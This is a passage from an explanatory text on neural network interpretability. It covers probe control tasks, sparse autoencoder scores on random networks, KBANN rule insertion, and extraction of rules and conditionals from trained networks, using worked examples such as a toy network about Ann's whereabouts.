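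More powerful probes create a related problem. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, but it also got 92.8 per cent of the random labels right. It often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe had combined signs of being a name with signs of being plural. If so, the rule "names ending in -s are plural" came from the probe, and a table listing it as one of ELMo's beliefs would be wrong.

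*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain information about random labels, so any success in predicting them must be due to the probe. Its own method, which obtains labels by prompting the model, got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right. By this measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly one could transmit the labels given the activations, which avoids having to tune the probe to make it selective.

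These objections concern how to measure a probe's contribution, not whether a control is needed. The control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, which is better evidence than their raw scores alone.

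The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for something recognisable. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activate it. They then score the description by whether a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the feature.

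In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They then scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, the scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

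Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So a feature can score highly even if it does little more than recognise a word, which is the shortcut Hewitt and Liang found in probes.

Some studies have found differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that description scores separated trained from random transformers with a single layer. Heap and colleagues' own results partly fit this, because small random models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed with size. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.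 Heap and colleagues reply that a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a definite meaning, and a random network may simply preserve that pattern. They say chess is different because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The autoencoders may be faithfully describing something that a random network computes, a possibility Heap and colleagues accept. In that case, though, what the autoencoders describe would come from the text and the architecture. Anyone who wants to list something an autoencoder finds as a learned belief should first check that it disappears, or at least becomes much weaker, in a random copy of the model.

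### Writing rules in and reading them out again

A more direct way to separate built-in beliefs from learned ones is to write the designers' beliefs into the weights, train the network, extract its rules and compare them with the originals. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes a method, KBANN, for the first two steps.

KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules. A condition that must hold gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must not hold gets −4. The unit adds up the weights of the conditions that are true and subtracts a threshold. If *P* conditions must hold, the threshold is 4 × (*P* − ½). Take the rule that Ann is out if it is Friday, it is afternoon and her bicycle is not in the rack. The weights are 4, 4 and −4, and the threshold is 6. On a Friday afternoon with an empty rack, the unit gets 8 − 6 = 2, which gives an output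 of 0.88. If the bicycle is there, or if it is morning, the result is −2 and the output is 0.12. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and sets the conclusion's threshold to 2, so that any one of the rules is enough.

If we use 2 instead of 4 in this recipe, the weights become 2, 2 and −2, and the threshold becomes 3. The network that learned about Ann from the log has almost the same numbers when we reverse its signs so that it predicts that Ann is *out*. Its weights are then 2.1, 1.8 and −2.2, and its threshold is 2.9. Without a record of the weights before training, nobody could tell from these numbers whether a designer had written the rule or training had found it.

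The rules may also be incomplete, so KBANN adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but the rules don't mention. It adds spare units too if the user wants them. It then connects neighbouring layers with links whose weights are close to zero. These links have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen them and so add conditions to a rule.

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in DNA analysis. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes in bacteria such as *E. coli*. The input was a sequence of 57 letters, each A, G, C or T. A colleague had taken the starting rules from the biological literature. They required, among other things, particular letters about 10 and 35 places before the point where the cell starts copying the gene. The rules were so strict that they matched none of the 53 promoters in the set of 106 sequences.

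The built-in rules were still a useful starting point. After training on 80 sequences, KBANN had an error rate of 7.5 per cent on new ones, about four percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. It needed only about 15 sequences to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out of its DNA message when making proteins. The starting rules classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly. KBANN again did much better than an ordinary network when there were few examples, but it was about two points worse with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that these rules contained too little information, or that they kept the network from finding a very different solution. The second explanation would mean that a built-in belief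 can affect what a network learns even when training is free to change that belief.

To find out which part of the built-in knowledge had helped with promoters, Towell and Shavlik kept KBANN's layout but replaced its starting weights with random ones. These networks did worse than KBANN and no better than ordinary networks. Another set of networks started with connections mainly to the letters that the rules mentioned. The best of these beat ordinary networks but not KBANN. They concluded that the layout and the starting weights had worked together. It would therefore make little sense to ask what percentage of the network's success was built in.

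When Towell and Shavlik reversed 30 per cent of the conditions in the promoter rules, KBANN did worse than an ordinary network. Irrelevant conditions did much less harm. KBANN still did better than the ordinary network when one was added for every two conditions in the original rules.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, supplied the remaining step, a method that turns the trained weights back into rules by grouping similar weights. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree, was 99 per cent for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions on the training examples. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. But when a network misclassified a training example, the rules reproduced the mistake only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for splice junctions. Comparing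 the old and new rules would therefore miss many of the mistakes the network had learned, which are what an auditor would most want to see.

The comparison also assumes that units keep their meaning. Suppose the unit for the letters around position −10 has come to respond to something else. The extracted rule would still have the old label, and it would look like a correction to a belief that the network no longer had. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable, but they cite an earlier doubt about whether this is true in general. In their 1994 paper they suggest penalising each weight for moving away from its starting value *w*₀, in proportion to

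(*w* − *w*₀)² / (1 + (*w* − *w*₀)²)

The penalty never exceeds 1, so strong evidence can still overturn a rule, but weights are less likely to change without it. The 1994 experiments did not use the penalty.

KBANN's splice-junction network had two kinds of built-in rules. Some were definitions, such as that the code letter Y stands for C or T, and Towell and Shavlik froze these so that training could not alter them. The others were starting points that training could change. If training changes one, the revised rule comes partly from the designers and partly from the data, and it should be on the list of learned beliefs with a note of the original.

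This method is harder to use on deeper networks. *Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) inserted and extracted rules one layer at a time. It left out the usual final stage of training the whole network together, because that stage can break down the separation between layers. Developers of language models train all the layers together and don't normally write rules into the weights first, so there is no original table to compare with.

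### What is built into a language model

The designers of a language model make many choices before training. They choose an architecture, usually one in which the model can use only earlier text to predict what comes next. They also choose a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before the network receives it, and a training objective, which is normally to predict the next token.

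The built-in parts of a network contain few beliefs about the world. A language model with random weights can't reliably complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and Heap and colleagues found that their randomised models predicted text very badly. We can therefore safely assume that a model learned the ordinary facts it contains. It is easier to mistake something built in for something learned when the pattern is simple, such as a feature for a single word. The tokeniser may already represent a common word as a single token, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise the word from its letters.

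Even the tokeniser, which is normally fixed before the weights are trained, contains information from data, because developers usually build it by counting which sequences of letters are frequent in a large body of text. The objective of predicting the next token rewards a model for reproducing a common misconception in contexts where people usually write it. If the model then repeats the misconception, the content came from the data, but the designers chose an objective that rewarded learning it.

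Instructions in the prompt belong on a separate list. For example, a company might add the sentence "Ann is on leave this week" to every conversation. Anyone with access to the prompt can read this sentence, and deleting it removes its effect without changing any weights. It resembles a condition in the coffee robot's code, except that the model is not guaranteed to act on it. The sentence is added after training, so it is not built in by the usual definition, but a person who sees only the model's answers might mistake it for a built-in or learned belief.

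Some influences on learning come from neither the data nor a deliberate choice. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can do equally well on the training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently on new inputs. Which one results depends partly on a preference for simple solutions. They illustrate this with a theory of Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs possible solutions by their probability given the data. Let *u* be a simple solution and *v* a complex one. For *n* examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly

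*n*(ℓ(*v*) − ℓ(*u*)) + (λ(*v*) − λ(*u*)) log *n*

where ℓ is a solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose "Ann is out on Fridays" has an average error 0.01 higher than the full rule about afternoons and bicycles, but a complexity 5 lower. The log-odds are then −0.01*n* + 5 log *n*. With 1,000 visits in the log this is about +25, so the learner prefers the crude rule. With 10,000 visits it is about −54, and the learner prefers the accurate one. The change comes at roughly 4,200 visits. This theory doesn't describe the usual training of neural networks exactly, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer the extension to it as a hypothesis. If it holds, a belief can be in the weights because of training and still owe its form to a preference that nobody wrote down.

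Other networks don't fit the usual division between a designed layout and learned weights. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Adam Gaier and David Ha searched automatically for layouts that could perform simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, when every connection had the same weight. The search kept layouts that worked over a range of values for that weight. Such a network's "knowledge" of balancing poles is in its layout, but it came from the search, not from a designer. A control that only changed the shared weight would wrongly suggest that the designers had supplied this knowledge.

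Conversely, researchers can choose a network's expectations in advance and use training to put them in its weights. In *Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths wanted a network to start with particular expectations about language, known as a prior. They specified which kinds of language were more probable, generated many examples, and trained the network's starting weights until it could learn a new language of this sort from little data.

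Ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, also gives the model expectations, though mostly ones that nobody chose individually. Suppose a hospital buys a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on its own records. The model's developer would say that the model learned its existing knowledge of medicine. For the hospital, that knowledge is more like something built in, because it was there from the start and affects what the model learns from the records. But further training can change it, unlike the symmetry of the sibling network. A rule table for the hospital's model would therefore have to record the stage at which each belief entered and whether retraining could remove it.

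## Reading rules off the weights of small networks

Towell and Shavlik could compare KBANN's rules before and after training because somebody had written the original rules. Most networks start from random weights, so anyone who wants a rule table has to derive all of it from the trained network. One approach, called decompositional extraction, works from the weights, one unit at a time. A program finds the input conditions that make each unit active and writes them as rules. It then combines the rules of neighbouring layers into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs.

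Researchers have been extracting rules from networks since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and identifies 81 distinct methods, decompositional and otherwise. Many date from the 1990s, after which interest declined until a recent revival. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) also covers other kinds of learned predictor and analyses 132 methods.

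### The rules of a single unit

Suppose a unit has four on/off inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with weights 4, 3, 3 and −2. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and it is active if the total is at least 5. If *a* and *b* are on, they contribute 7, and *d* can take away at most 2, which leaves 5. So the rule "if *a* and *b*, then the unit is active" has no exceptions.

A subset search finds all such rules by trying single conditions, then pairs, then larger combinations. It sets every input that a combination doesn't mention to the least favourable value, which is off for a positive weight and on for a negative one.

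| Conditions tried | Lowest possible total | Enough to reach 5? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 − 2 = 2 | No |
| *a* and *b* | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 | Yes |
| *a* and *c* | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 | Yes |
| *b* and *c* | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | No |
| *b* and *c* and not *d* | 3 + 3 = 6 | Yes |

Larger combinations such as "*a* and *b* and *c*" add nothing, because they contain a rule the search has already found. The three rules that remain give the right output for all 16 possible inputs. In the version of Ann's network that predicts she is out, the same search finds only the earlier rule about Friday afternoons and the missing bicycle.

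The difficulty is the number of combinations of inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that a unit with *n* on/off inputs can have as many as 2^*n* distinct input sets. That is 16 for four inputs, about a million for 20, and about a quadrillion for 50. Some methods therefore limit the number of conditions in a rule, or try only combinations that occur in the dataset. These shortcuts can miss rules, as a limit of two conditions would miss "*b* and *c* and not *d*".

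For some units there is a faster method. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, first remove the negative weights by rewriting the inputs. Losing 2 when *d* is on is the same as gaining 2 when *d* is off and having a threshold 2 higher, so the unit above is active when

4*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* + 2(not *d*) ≥ 7

The algorithm then takes the largest weight. If that weight reaches the threshold alone, its input is sufficient, and the algorithm joins it to the rest of the rule with "or". If the other weights can't reach the threshold without it, its input is necessary, and the algorithm joins it with "and". Here neither is true, because the largest weight is 4, the threshold is 7, and the other weights add up to 8. The algorithm therefore handles *a* on and *a* off separately. With *a* on, the other inputs have to contribute at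 least 3, so either *b* or *c* is enough. With *a* off, they have to contribute at least 7, which requires *b*, *c* and not *d*. The result is "*a* and either *b* or *c*, or else *b* and *c* and not *d*", which is the same three rules in a shorter form.

Liu and colleagues also extract rules with probabilities. Let *T*(*i*, *s*) be the probability that the inputs from number *i* onwards contribute at least *s*, let *w*ᵢ be the weight of input *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that it is on. Then

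*T*(*i*, *s*) = *p*ᵢ *T*(*i* + 1, *s* − *w*ᵢ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) *T*(*i* + 1, *s*)

If every input is on half the time, the unit is active with probability ¾ when *a* is on and ⅛ when *a* is off, which gives ½ × ¾ + ½ × ⅛ = 7/16 overall. We could therefore describe the unit roughly with the single rule "if *a*, then usually active", where "usually" means 75 per cent of the time. The 75 per cent figure depends on the inputs being independent, and often they aren't. In Ann's case, an empty rack is more likely on a Friday afternoon.

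### Counting conditions instead of listing them

Whether a unit turns on often depends on how many of its inputs are on and hardly at all on which ones. Liu and colleagues describe a unit with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8. Any two inputs are enough to reach the threshold and no single input is, so "at least 2 of the 5" describes the unit exactly. An earlier algorithm lists all ten pairs instead.

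Rules of this form are called M-of-N rules, and Towell and Shavlik designed their 1993 extraction method to produce them. We can apply its six steps to the unit with weights 4, 3, 3 and −2.

1. Group the weights that are similar. The weights 4, 3 and 3 form one group, and −2 forms another.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group. The weights of *a*, *b* and *c* become 3.33, and the weight of *d* stays at −2.
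3. Eliminate any group that makes no significant difference to whether the unit is active. Suppose *d* seldom matters in the training examples, so the algorithm drops it.
4. Re-optimise the thresholds by training them again with the weights fixed. Any threshold above 3.33 and no higher than 6.67 requires exactly two inputs to be on, so 5 will still do.
5. Extract the rule. The unit is active if 3.33 times the number of inputs on among *a*, *b* and *c* is at least 5.
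6. Simplify it. The unit is active if at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c* are on.

This rule agrees with the original unit on 15 of the 16 input combinations. The exception is when *b*, *c* and *d* are on and *a* is off. The original total is then 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, so the unit is inactive, but the rule makes it active because two of the rule's three inputs are on.

Keeping *d* would not have prevented this. Averaging treats 4 and 3 as the same number, so the inputs *b*, *c* and *d* give the same total as *a*, *b* and *d*, which is 4.67. The original unit is inactive in the first case and active in the second, and no threshold can separate two equal totals.

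If all 16 inputs are equally common, the rule has a fidelity of 94 per cent. If the one exception made up 30 per cent of inputs in practice, fidelity would be 70 per cent. Fidelity therefore depends on the inputs as well as the rule, so a figure from one hospital or year may not apply to another.

The first four steps also change the network, so the rules describe the altered version, and Towell and Shavlik had to measure the rules' fidelity to the original. They also reported that their rules were better than those from earlier extraction methods and from programs that refine symbolic rules without a network. Their networks probably suited the method, because KBANN gives the conditions of a rule equal weights at the start. There is less reason to expect the weights to form tidy groups in a network that starts with random weights.

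### Joining the layers

Suppose the unit with inputs *a* to *d* is in a middle layer and connects, with a weight of 6, to an output unit whose threshold is 4. If the middle unit is on, the output unit receives 6 and is active. We can then substitute the middle unit's three rules into this one to get rules that go directly from the inputs to the output, such as "if *a* and *b*, then the output is active".

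In most trained networks, however, a middle unit can also be partly on. If the unit applies the same function as Ann's network, its activation is only 0.5 when *a*, *b* and *d* are on, because its total equals its threshold. The output unit then receives 3, which is below its threshold. Each rule is right about its own unit if we count 0.5 as on, but the rule made by joining them is wrong.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues say that decompositional methods generally assume hidden and output units are fully on or off after training. Some methods encourage this, for example by using a steeper activation function, which produces fewer values in between.

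Liu and colleagues tested whether their rules still hold under this simplification. They trained networks with the usual smooth function, extracted rules as if each unit were either on or off, and combined the rules layer by layer. To keep the rules short, they allowed at most three conditions per term.

One test used a known rule from a published model of cell division, in which a protein's state depends on five others. The 16,384 examples were generated from this rule, with ten irrelevant inputs added. The algorithm recovered the correct rule from each of three networks with different layouts. This is good evidence that the method can work, though only for a rule of a form the algorithm was designed to express.

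They also used the votes of 232 members of the US Congress on 16 issues in 1984. All three networks gave the same rule, that a member is a Democrat if they voted against freezing doctors' fees, or if they voted for the budget resolution, against a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons and for cutting back a synthetic fuels corporation. The rule classifies 98.3 per cent of the members correctly. For 5,644 mushrooms, all three networks gave the rule that a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and doesn't leave a green spore print. This rule is right for 99.7 per cent of the mushrooms and wrong for about 17.

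These percentages measure how often the rules agree with the data, and a rule can be accurate without describing the network. Liu and colleagues also ran a decision-tree program on the mushroom data without a network. It found the same rule about smell, without the green spore print, and was right 98.7 per cent of the time. Better evidence that the networks had learned these rules is that the algorithm derived them from the weights and got the same ones from three network layouts.

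The short mushroom rule also depended on when training stopped. When Liu and colleagues trained one of the networks further, until its error on the training data was very small, the extracted rule had more than 20 conditions, even with the limit on the length of terms. They attribute this to overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training data. They advise choosing the stopping point carefully, which is reasonable if the goal is a good rule about mushrooms. But if the overfitted network is the one in use, the long rule is closer to what it has learned.

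### Conditionals as beliefs

None of these methods depends on calling the extracted rules beliefs. *Extraction of Conditional Belief Bases and the System Z Ranking Model* (Wilhelm, Hahn and Kern-Isberner, 2024) does use the word, in a sense taken from logic. Its rules are conditionals of the form "if *A*, then usually *B*", and a finite set of them is a belief base. They resemble Ramsey's rules for judging, except that "usually" explicitly allows exceptions.

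Rules that have exceptions can conflict. For example, penguins are usually birds, birds usually fly, and penguins usually don't fly. Someone told only that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, although Tweety is presumably also a bird. System Z, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1990, reaches this conclusion by ranking the rules and then ranking possible situations by the rules they break.

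It first finds the rules that can be satisfied without breaking any other. A flying bird that isn't a penguin satisfies "birds usually fly" and breaks no rules, so that rule goes to level 0. The two rules about penguins fail this test, because every possible penguin breaks at least one rule. Once "birds usually fly" is set aside, a flightless penguin that is a bird satisfies both remaining rules, so they go to level 1.

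A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other situation has a rank one higher than the highest level among the rules it breaks, and situations with lower ranks are more plausible. If Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, he breaks only the level 0 rule, so that situation has rank 1. If he is a bird that flies, he breaks a level 1 rule, so that situation has rank 2. System Z therefore concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. It would treat "Ann is usually in" and "on Friday afternoons when her bicycle is gone, Ann is usually out" the same way, and the more specific rule would take precedence.

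### One conditional for each connection

The simplest way to get conditionals from a network is to write one for each connection. If the weight from one unit to another is positive, the conditional is "if the first is active, then usually the second is active". If the weight is negative, the conclusion is that the second is usually inactive. Wilhelm and colleagues call these synaptic conditionals. They also consider a backward version, which goes from an active unit to the units that feed it.

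They show that both versions fail on a small network with three inputs (*x*₁ to *x*₃), three middle units (*h*₁ to *h*₃) and three outputs (*y*₁ to *y*₃). They count a unit as active if its activation is at least 0.7, inactive if it is at most 0.3, and ambiguous in between. When the inputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are active and *x*₃ is inactive. The output *y*₃ is then 0.844, so it is active.

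The forward conditionals can't establish this. The weight from *x*₁ to *h*₁ is −1.27, so *h*₁ should usually be inactive, but the weight from *x*₂ to *h*₁ is 1.23, so it should usually be active. A conditional is therefore broken whether *h*₁ is active or not. All 18 conditionals are at level 0, so breaking one gives a situation rank 1, and breaking more doesn't raise the rank. Situations with *y*₃ active and inactive then have the same rank, so neither is more plausible under System Z.

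The backward conditionals are even worse, because they lead to the wrong answer. They include "if *y*₃ is active, then usually *h*₁ is active" and "if *h*₁ is active, then usually *x*₁ is inactive". Since *x*₁ is active, any situation with *y*₃ active violates one of these two. A situation with *y*₃ inactive need not violate any conditional, so System Z concludes that *y*₃ is inactive.

A synaptic conditional keeps the sign of a weight and discards its size. The weight from *x*₃ to *h*₂ is −0.09 and the weight from *x*₃ to *h*₃ is 1.96, but each becomes one conditional that counts the same as the other. The translation also treats each connection separately, even though a unit responds to all its inputs together.

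### Combinations that are enough

Wilhelm and colleagues' solution is related to the subset search. A sufficient activator of a unit is a combination of active and inactive predecessors that guarantees the unit is active, regardless of the state of the other predecessors. A sufficient inactivator is a combination that guarantees the unit is inactive.

The weights into *h*₂ are 0.91, 0.81 and −0.09. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are active. In the worst case both are only 0.7 and *x*₃ is 1, so the total is 0.7 × (0.91 + 0.81) − 0.09 = 1.11. That gives an activation of 0.75, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ together are a sufficient activator. With *x*₁ alone the activation could be as low as 0.63, which isn't enough. Starting from 0.7 rather than 1 allows for units that are only partly on, which avoids the error in the joined rules above.

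The method keeps only the smallest such combinations and writes at most two conditionals for each unit, one for being active and one for being inactive. The example network yields six conditionals.

| If | Then usually |
|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₃ are active and *x*₂ is inactive | *h*₁ is inactive |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ are active | *h*₂ is active |
| *x*₃ is active | *h*₃ is active |
| *h*₁ and *h*₃ are active and *h*₂ is inactive | *y*₁ is active |
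| *h*₁ and *h*₃ are active and *h*₂ is inactive | *y*₂ is inactive |
| *h*₂ is active, or *h*₁ is active and *h*₃ is inactive | *y*₃ is active |

The table now gives the right answer for the inputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Since *x*₁ and *x*₂ are active, *h*₂ is active, which makes *y*₃ active.

Wilhelm and colleagues prove that a belief base extracted in this way is always consistent. Their central result is that whenever System Z classifies an input using the extracted conditionals, the network classifies it the same way. The network may also make classifications that don't follow from the conditionals.

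In the paper's own example, if each of the three inputs can be 0 or 1, the network makes *y*₃ active for all eight combinations, but the table implies this for only the two in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. We also can't use the table's conditionals for *y*₁ and *y*₂ starting from the inputs, because both require *h*₁ to be active and no conditional concludes that it is. From inputs to outputs, the six lines amount to the single rule "if *x*₁ and *x*₂, then *y*₃". The table omits the most informative statement about these eight combinations, that *y*₃ is always active, because the method assumes the worst case for each unit separately, and these worst cases often can't occur together.

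The result about invented inferences also seems to need an extra condition. Suppose a table contains "if *x* is active, then *h*₁", "if *x* is inactive, then *h*₂" and "if *h*₁ or *h*₂, then *y*". These imply *y* if *x* must be either active or inactive, as the logic assumes, but in the network *x* can also be ambiguous. Let the weights from *x* to *h*₁ and *h*₂ be 20 and −20, with constants of −13.1 and 6.9, and let *y* have a weight of 3 from each and a constant of −1.25. By the definitions above, all three conditionals belong in the table. But when *x* is 0.5, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both about 0.04 and *y* is 0.27, so *y* is inactive in the network although the table implies that it is active. Such errors occur only in cases that depend on an ambiguous unit, but an auditor should know that they exist.

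Unlike in the penguin case, these "usually" conditionals have no exceptions in the network, because a sufficient activator guarantees its conclusion. All six conditionals in the network example are at level 0, and System Z has no conflicts to resolve. They are strict rules that cover few cases, whereas "Ann is usually in" covers most cases and is sometimes wrong. A rule table meant to predict a network's behaviour probably needs some rules like the one about Ann.

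Wilhelm and colleagues support the method with proofs and this one worked example. They don't extract a table from a network trained on real data or measure how many inputs a typical table covers. They leave the effect of the tolerance, here 0.3, on the table to later work. They also plan to look for *necessary* activators, conditions without which a unit can't be active, which would further limit the possible classifications.

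Some of the conditionals are also hard to read as beliefs. If the input *x*₁ stands for Friday and the output *y*₃ for Ann being out, the rule joining them is at least a candidate for a belief about Ann. But "If *h*₂ is active, then usually *y*₃ is active" describes the network's wiring. To read it as a belief, somebody would first have to find out what the hidden unit *h*₂ represents, and it may not represent anything people have a word for.

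### Keeping the weights in the conditionals

Synaptic conditionals fail because they discard the size of the weights. One remedy is to keep it by attaching a number to each statement of the form "typical *C*s are *D*s", as Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) do in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. A positive number makes the statement more plausible and a negative one less plausible.

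In one example, an employee's typicality is the sum of the weights for the properties he has, which are 100 for having a boss, −50 for being young and −70 for having classes. Tom and Bob are both employees and neither is young. Tom has classes and no boss, so his total is −70. Bob has a boss and no classes, so his total is 100, and he is the more typical employee. Tom may be the more typical student, because having classes has a weight of 80 for students. Answering a question about employed students requires combining the two rankings. One person ranks above another overall only if he is at least as typical in both respects and more typical in one, so neither man ranks above the other if Tom is the more typical student.

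The totals are calculated like a unit's weighted sum. Our unit with inputs *a* to *d* would become four statements: its typical cases have *a* (4), *b* (3), *c* (3) and *d* (−2). A case's total would be the sum that the unit compares with its threshold. Giordano and Theseider Dupré translate a trained multilayer network into a set of such weighted statements. They use it to prove that the logical interpretations they build from the network's activations are models of the network in the technical sense. A computer can then check whether a general statement holds across a chosen set of inputs.

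This loses much less than Wilhelm and colleagues' table, but it explains less. Because it has one weighted statement for each connection, it is readable only when the network is tiny, as with the printout of Ann's four numbers. It is mainly useful for questions that a program can check, such as whether every typical case of one class also belongs to another.

### Networks with more layers

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) observed in *DeepRED* that most earlier work dealt with networks that have a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). DeepRED extends an older method called CRED to networks with several hidden layers. It describes units with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions learned from examples. Each example pairs the values that enter a unit with the resulting activation.

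For the unit with weights 4, 3, 3 and −2, a tree might first test whether *a* is on. If so, it tests *b*, and if *b* is off, *c*. If *a* is off, it tests *b*, *c* and *d* in turn. Three paths through this tree end in "active", matching the three rules from the subset search. In a real network the tests would use thresholds, such as whether a middle unit's activation is above 0.6. The program describes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, that layer in terms of the one before, and so on down to the inputs, then merges the results.

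A tree avoids the search through all combinations, but it can learn only from the examples it gets. If no example has *b*, *c* and *d* on with *a* off, the tree could describe the unit as "at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c*". A subset search would get that case right because the weights determine the answer. So although DeepRED looks inside the network, its rules also depend on which data was run through it.

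El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe two successors to DeepRED, called REM-D and ECLAIRE. REM-D uses a newer tree-learning program and saves time and memory by merging each set of rules as soon as it is ready, whereas DeepRED first extracts the rules for all the layers. The running time of both REM-D and DeepRED can grow exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set. ECLAIRE aims to avoid this growth. It still fits decision trees to the network's internal activations, and needs no special training or pruning of the network.

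A table of rules for a practical problem can be small, as Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) show in *From MLPs to Logic*. They trained one network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, using a dataset of 569 cases, and another to predict diabetes. They fitted a single decision tree to each network's answers, rather than reading its weights, and turned the tree's paths into rules. They then tested which rules they could remove.

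| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 94% | 77% |
| Rules extracted | 14 | 31 |
| Accuracy of all extracted rules | 89% | 72% |
| Rules kept | 4 | 8 |
| Accuracy of the rules kept | 92% | 73% |

Losing only two percentage points of accuracy is impressive for four rules that a doctor could read in a minute. For breast cancer, Alsowail and colleagues tried removing each rule, each pair and each group of three, 469 combinations in all. Removing one rule cut accuracy from 89 to 36 per cent, while removing one group of three raised it to 92 per cent.

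Choosing rules by their accuracy makes sense for building a good classifier, but it can make the rules a less faithful description of the network. Suppose the network has wrongly learned that a certain harmless texture indicates cancer, and one of the 14 rules captures this. Removing that rule would improve accuracy but hide the network's mistake from anyone reading the table.

Alsowail and colleagues say that the tree only approximates the network, and that they have to assess the approximation separately by measuring fidelity. The accuracy figures don't determine fidelity. The eight diabetes rules are wrong in 27 per cent of test cases and the network in 23 per cent, so the two could agree in anywhere from 50 per cent of cases, if their errors never coincide, to 96 per cent, if their errors overlap as much as possible.

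## Recovering rules by questioning the network

Alsowail and colleagues derived their tumour rules from the network's outputs alone. *X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) calls this the pedagogical approach, in which a program treats the network as a black box and learns rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. The program can ignore the number of layers and the meaning of the hidden units, but the rules it learns depend on which inputs it tries.

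### Growing a tree from the network's answers

In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe TREPAN, a 1995 program that generates its own inputs. An ordinary tree-learning program divides a fixed set of examples at every test, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few examples. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs for each test and run them through the network.

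We can try TREPAN on the unit with weights 4, 3, 3 and −2 and a threshold of 5. TREPAN has no access to these numbers. It can only switch *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* on or off and record whether the unit is active. We assume all 16 combinations are equally common.

The tree starts as a single node that covers every input. TREPAN first finds the one condition that best separates active cases from inactive ones, which here is whether *a* is on. It then adds conditions one at a time to improve the test, and each time it either keeps the number of conditions that must hold or raises it by one. Here, the test "*a*" becomes "both *a* and *b*", and then "at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c*". Adding *d* would make the test worse, so the search stops.

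If fewer than two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on, the unit is always inactive, and TREPAN ends that branch with the answer "inactive". On the other branch, the unit is active for seven of the eight combinations. TREPAN generates random inputs for this branch, all with at least two of the three on. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it ended a branch once it was very likely that at least 95 per cent of the cases there had the same answer. Here the figure is 87.5 per cent, so it adds a test for *a* and, where *a* is off, a test for *d*. The finished tree is right for all 16 inputs, including the one that the M-of-N rule got wrong. If that exception had made up only 3 per cent of the branch, TREPAN would probably have stopped before finding it.

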